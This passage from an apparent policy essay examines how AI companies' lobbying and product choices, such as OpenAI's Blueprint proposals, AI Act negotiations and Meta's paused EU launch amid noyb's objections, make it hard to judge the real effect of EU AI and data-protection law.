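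A lab that helped write a rule may already be doing what the rule requires, which weakens any comparison of its conduct before and after the law. OpenAI's Blueprint recommended that lawmakers require AI providers to show that they have effective tools against child sexual abuse material, and described the company's own protections as long-standing. The AI Omnibus later banned systems without adequate safeguards against producing such material. If OpenAI's systems comply, the ban will not have been the reason, although it may still change the conduct of a competitor that had no safeguards.

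OpenAI likewise asked lawmakers to accept software that estimates or predicts a user's age, with a way to appeal, instead of making everyone show an identity document at the start. It was already introducing age prediction in ChatGPT. A European law along these lines would match the product, and an observer who knew only the dates of the law and of later compliance would overestimate the law's effect.

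Lobbying can also make a law look weaker than it was, because nobody can observe the changes a stricter draft would have caused. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, the model it was then selling, was not in itself a high-risk system. The final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. If it had, labs might have had to redesign their models or keep them out of Europe. The French, German and Italian governments also sought changes, opposing binding rules for the models themselves in November 2023.

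A company that expects a postponement has another reason to delay its engineering work. Outsiders would then see no redesigned products and might conclude that the law had no effect, even though it had moved money from engineering to lobbying.

Some product changes are easier to interpret because companies have no political reason to mention them. OpenAI says in the Blueprint that business and education customers can keep their stored data in the EU and have the model process their requests there. Many European customers ask for this because the GDPR, though it doesn't require it, restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection. OpenAI says the option helps with compliance, and customers can check that it exists. The option also serves governments that want more control over their digital infrastructure for reasons unrelated to privacy, so the GDPR is only part of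 the reason for it.

### The reply from privacy and consumer groups

Privacy groups answer that companies blame regulation for their own choices. When Meta paused its AI plans in June 2024, noyb said the GDPR would let Meta offer its AI in Europe at any time if it asked users to opt in, and that Meta had chosen not to ask. The Commission said much the same about Apple and Siri AI, though under a different law.

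noyb is right that the GDPR did not forbid the product. But an opt-in would have given Meta much less data. The law made the option that Meta preferred risky, and Meta then chose to wait instead of using the option that was certainly lawful. Both accounts can be true at once. "Regulation delayed the product" leaves out the company's decision, and "the company chose to delay it" leaves out why the decision was different in Europe.

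Campaigners also have interests, since groups such as noyb exist to defend strict data protection and gain support when they can show that a company had an alternative. In November 2025, 127 organisations called the Commission's Digital Omnibus the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, objected that the proposals would mainly benefit large technology companies. This turned out to be only partly true for the AI Act, because the labs' own duties as model providers kept their dates. The objection is stronger for the GDPR proposals, which would give Meta and other labs a firmer legal basis for training on personal data.

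Meta could settle part of the argument by publishing how many Europeans have objected to the use of their posts, which would show how much data it has lost through the opt-out. A trial in one country of opt-in consent, which noyb proposed, would show how much more it would have lost under that system.
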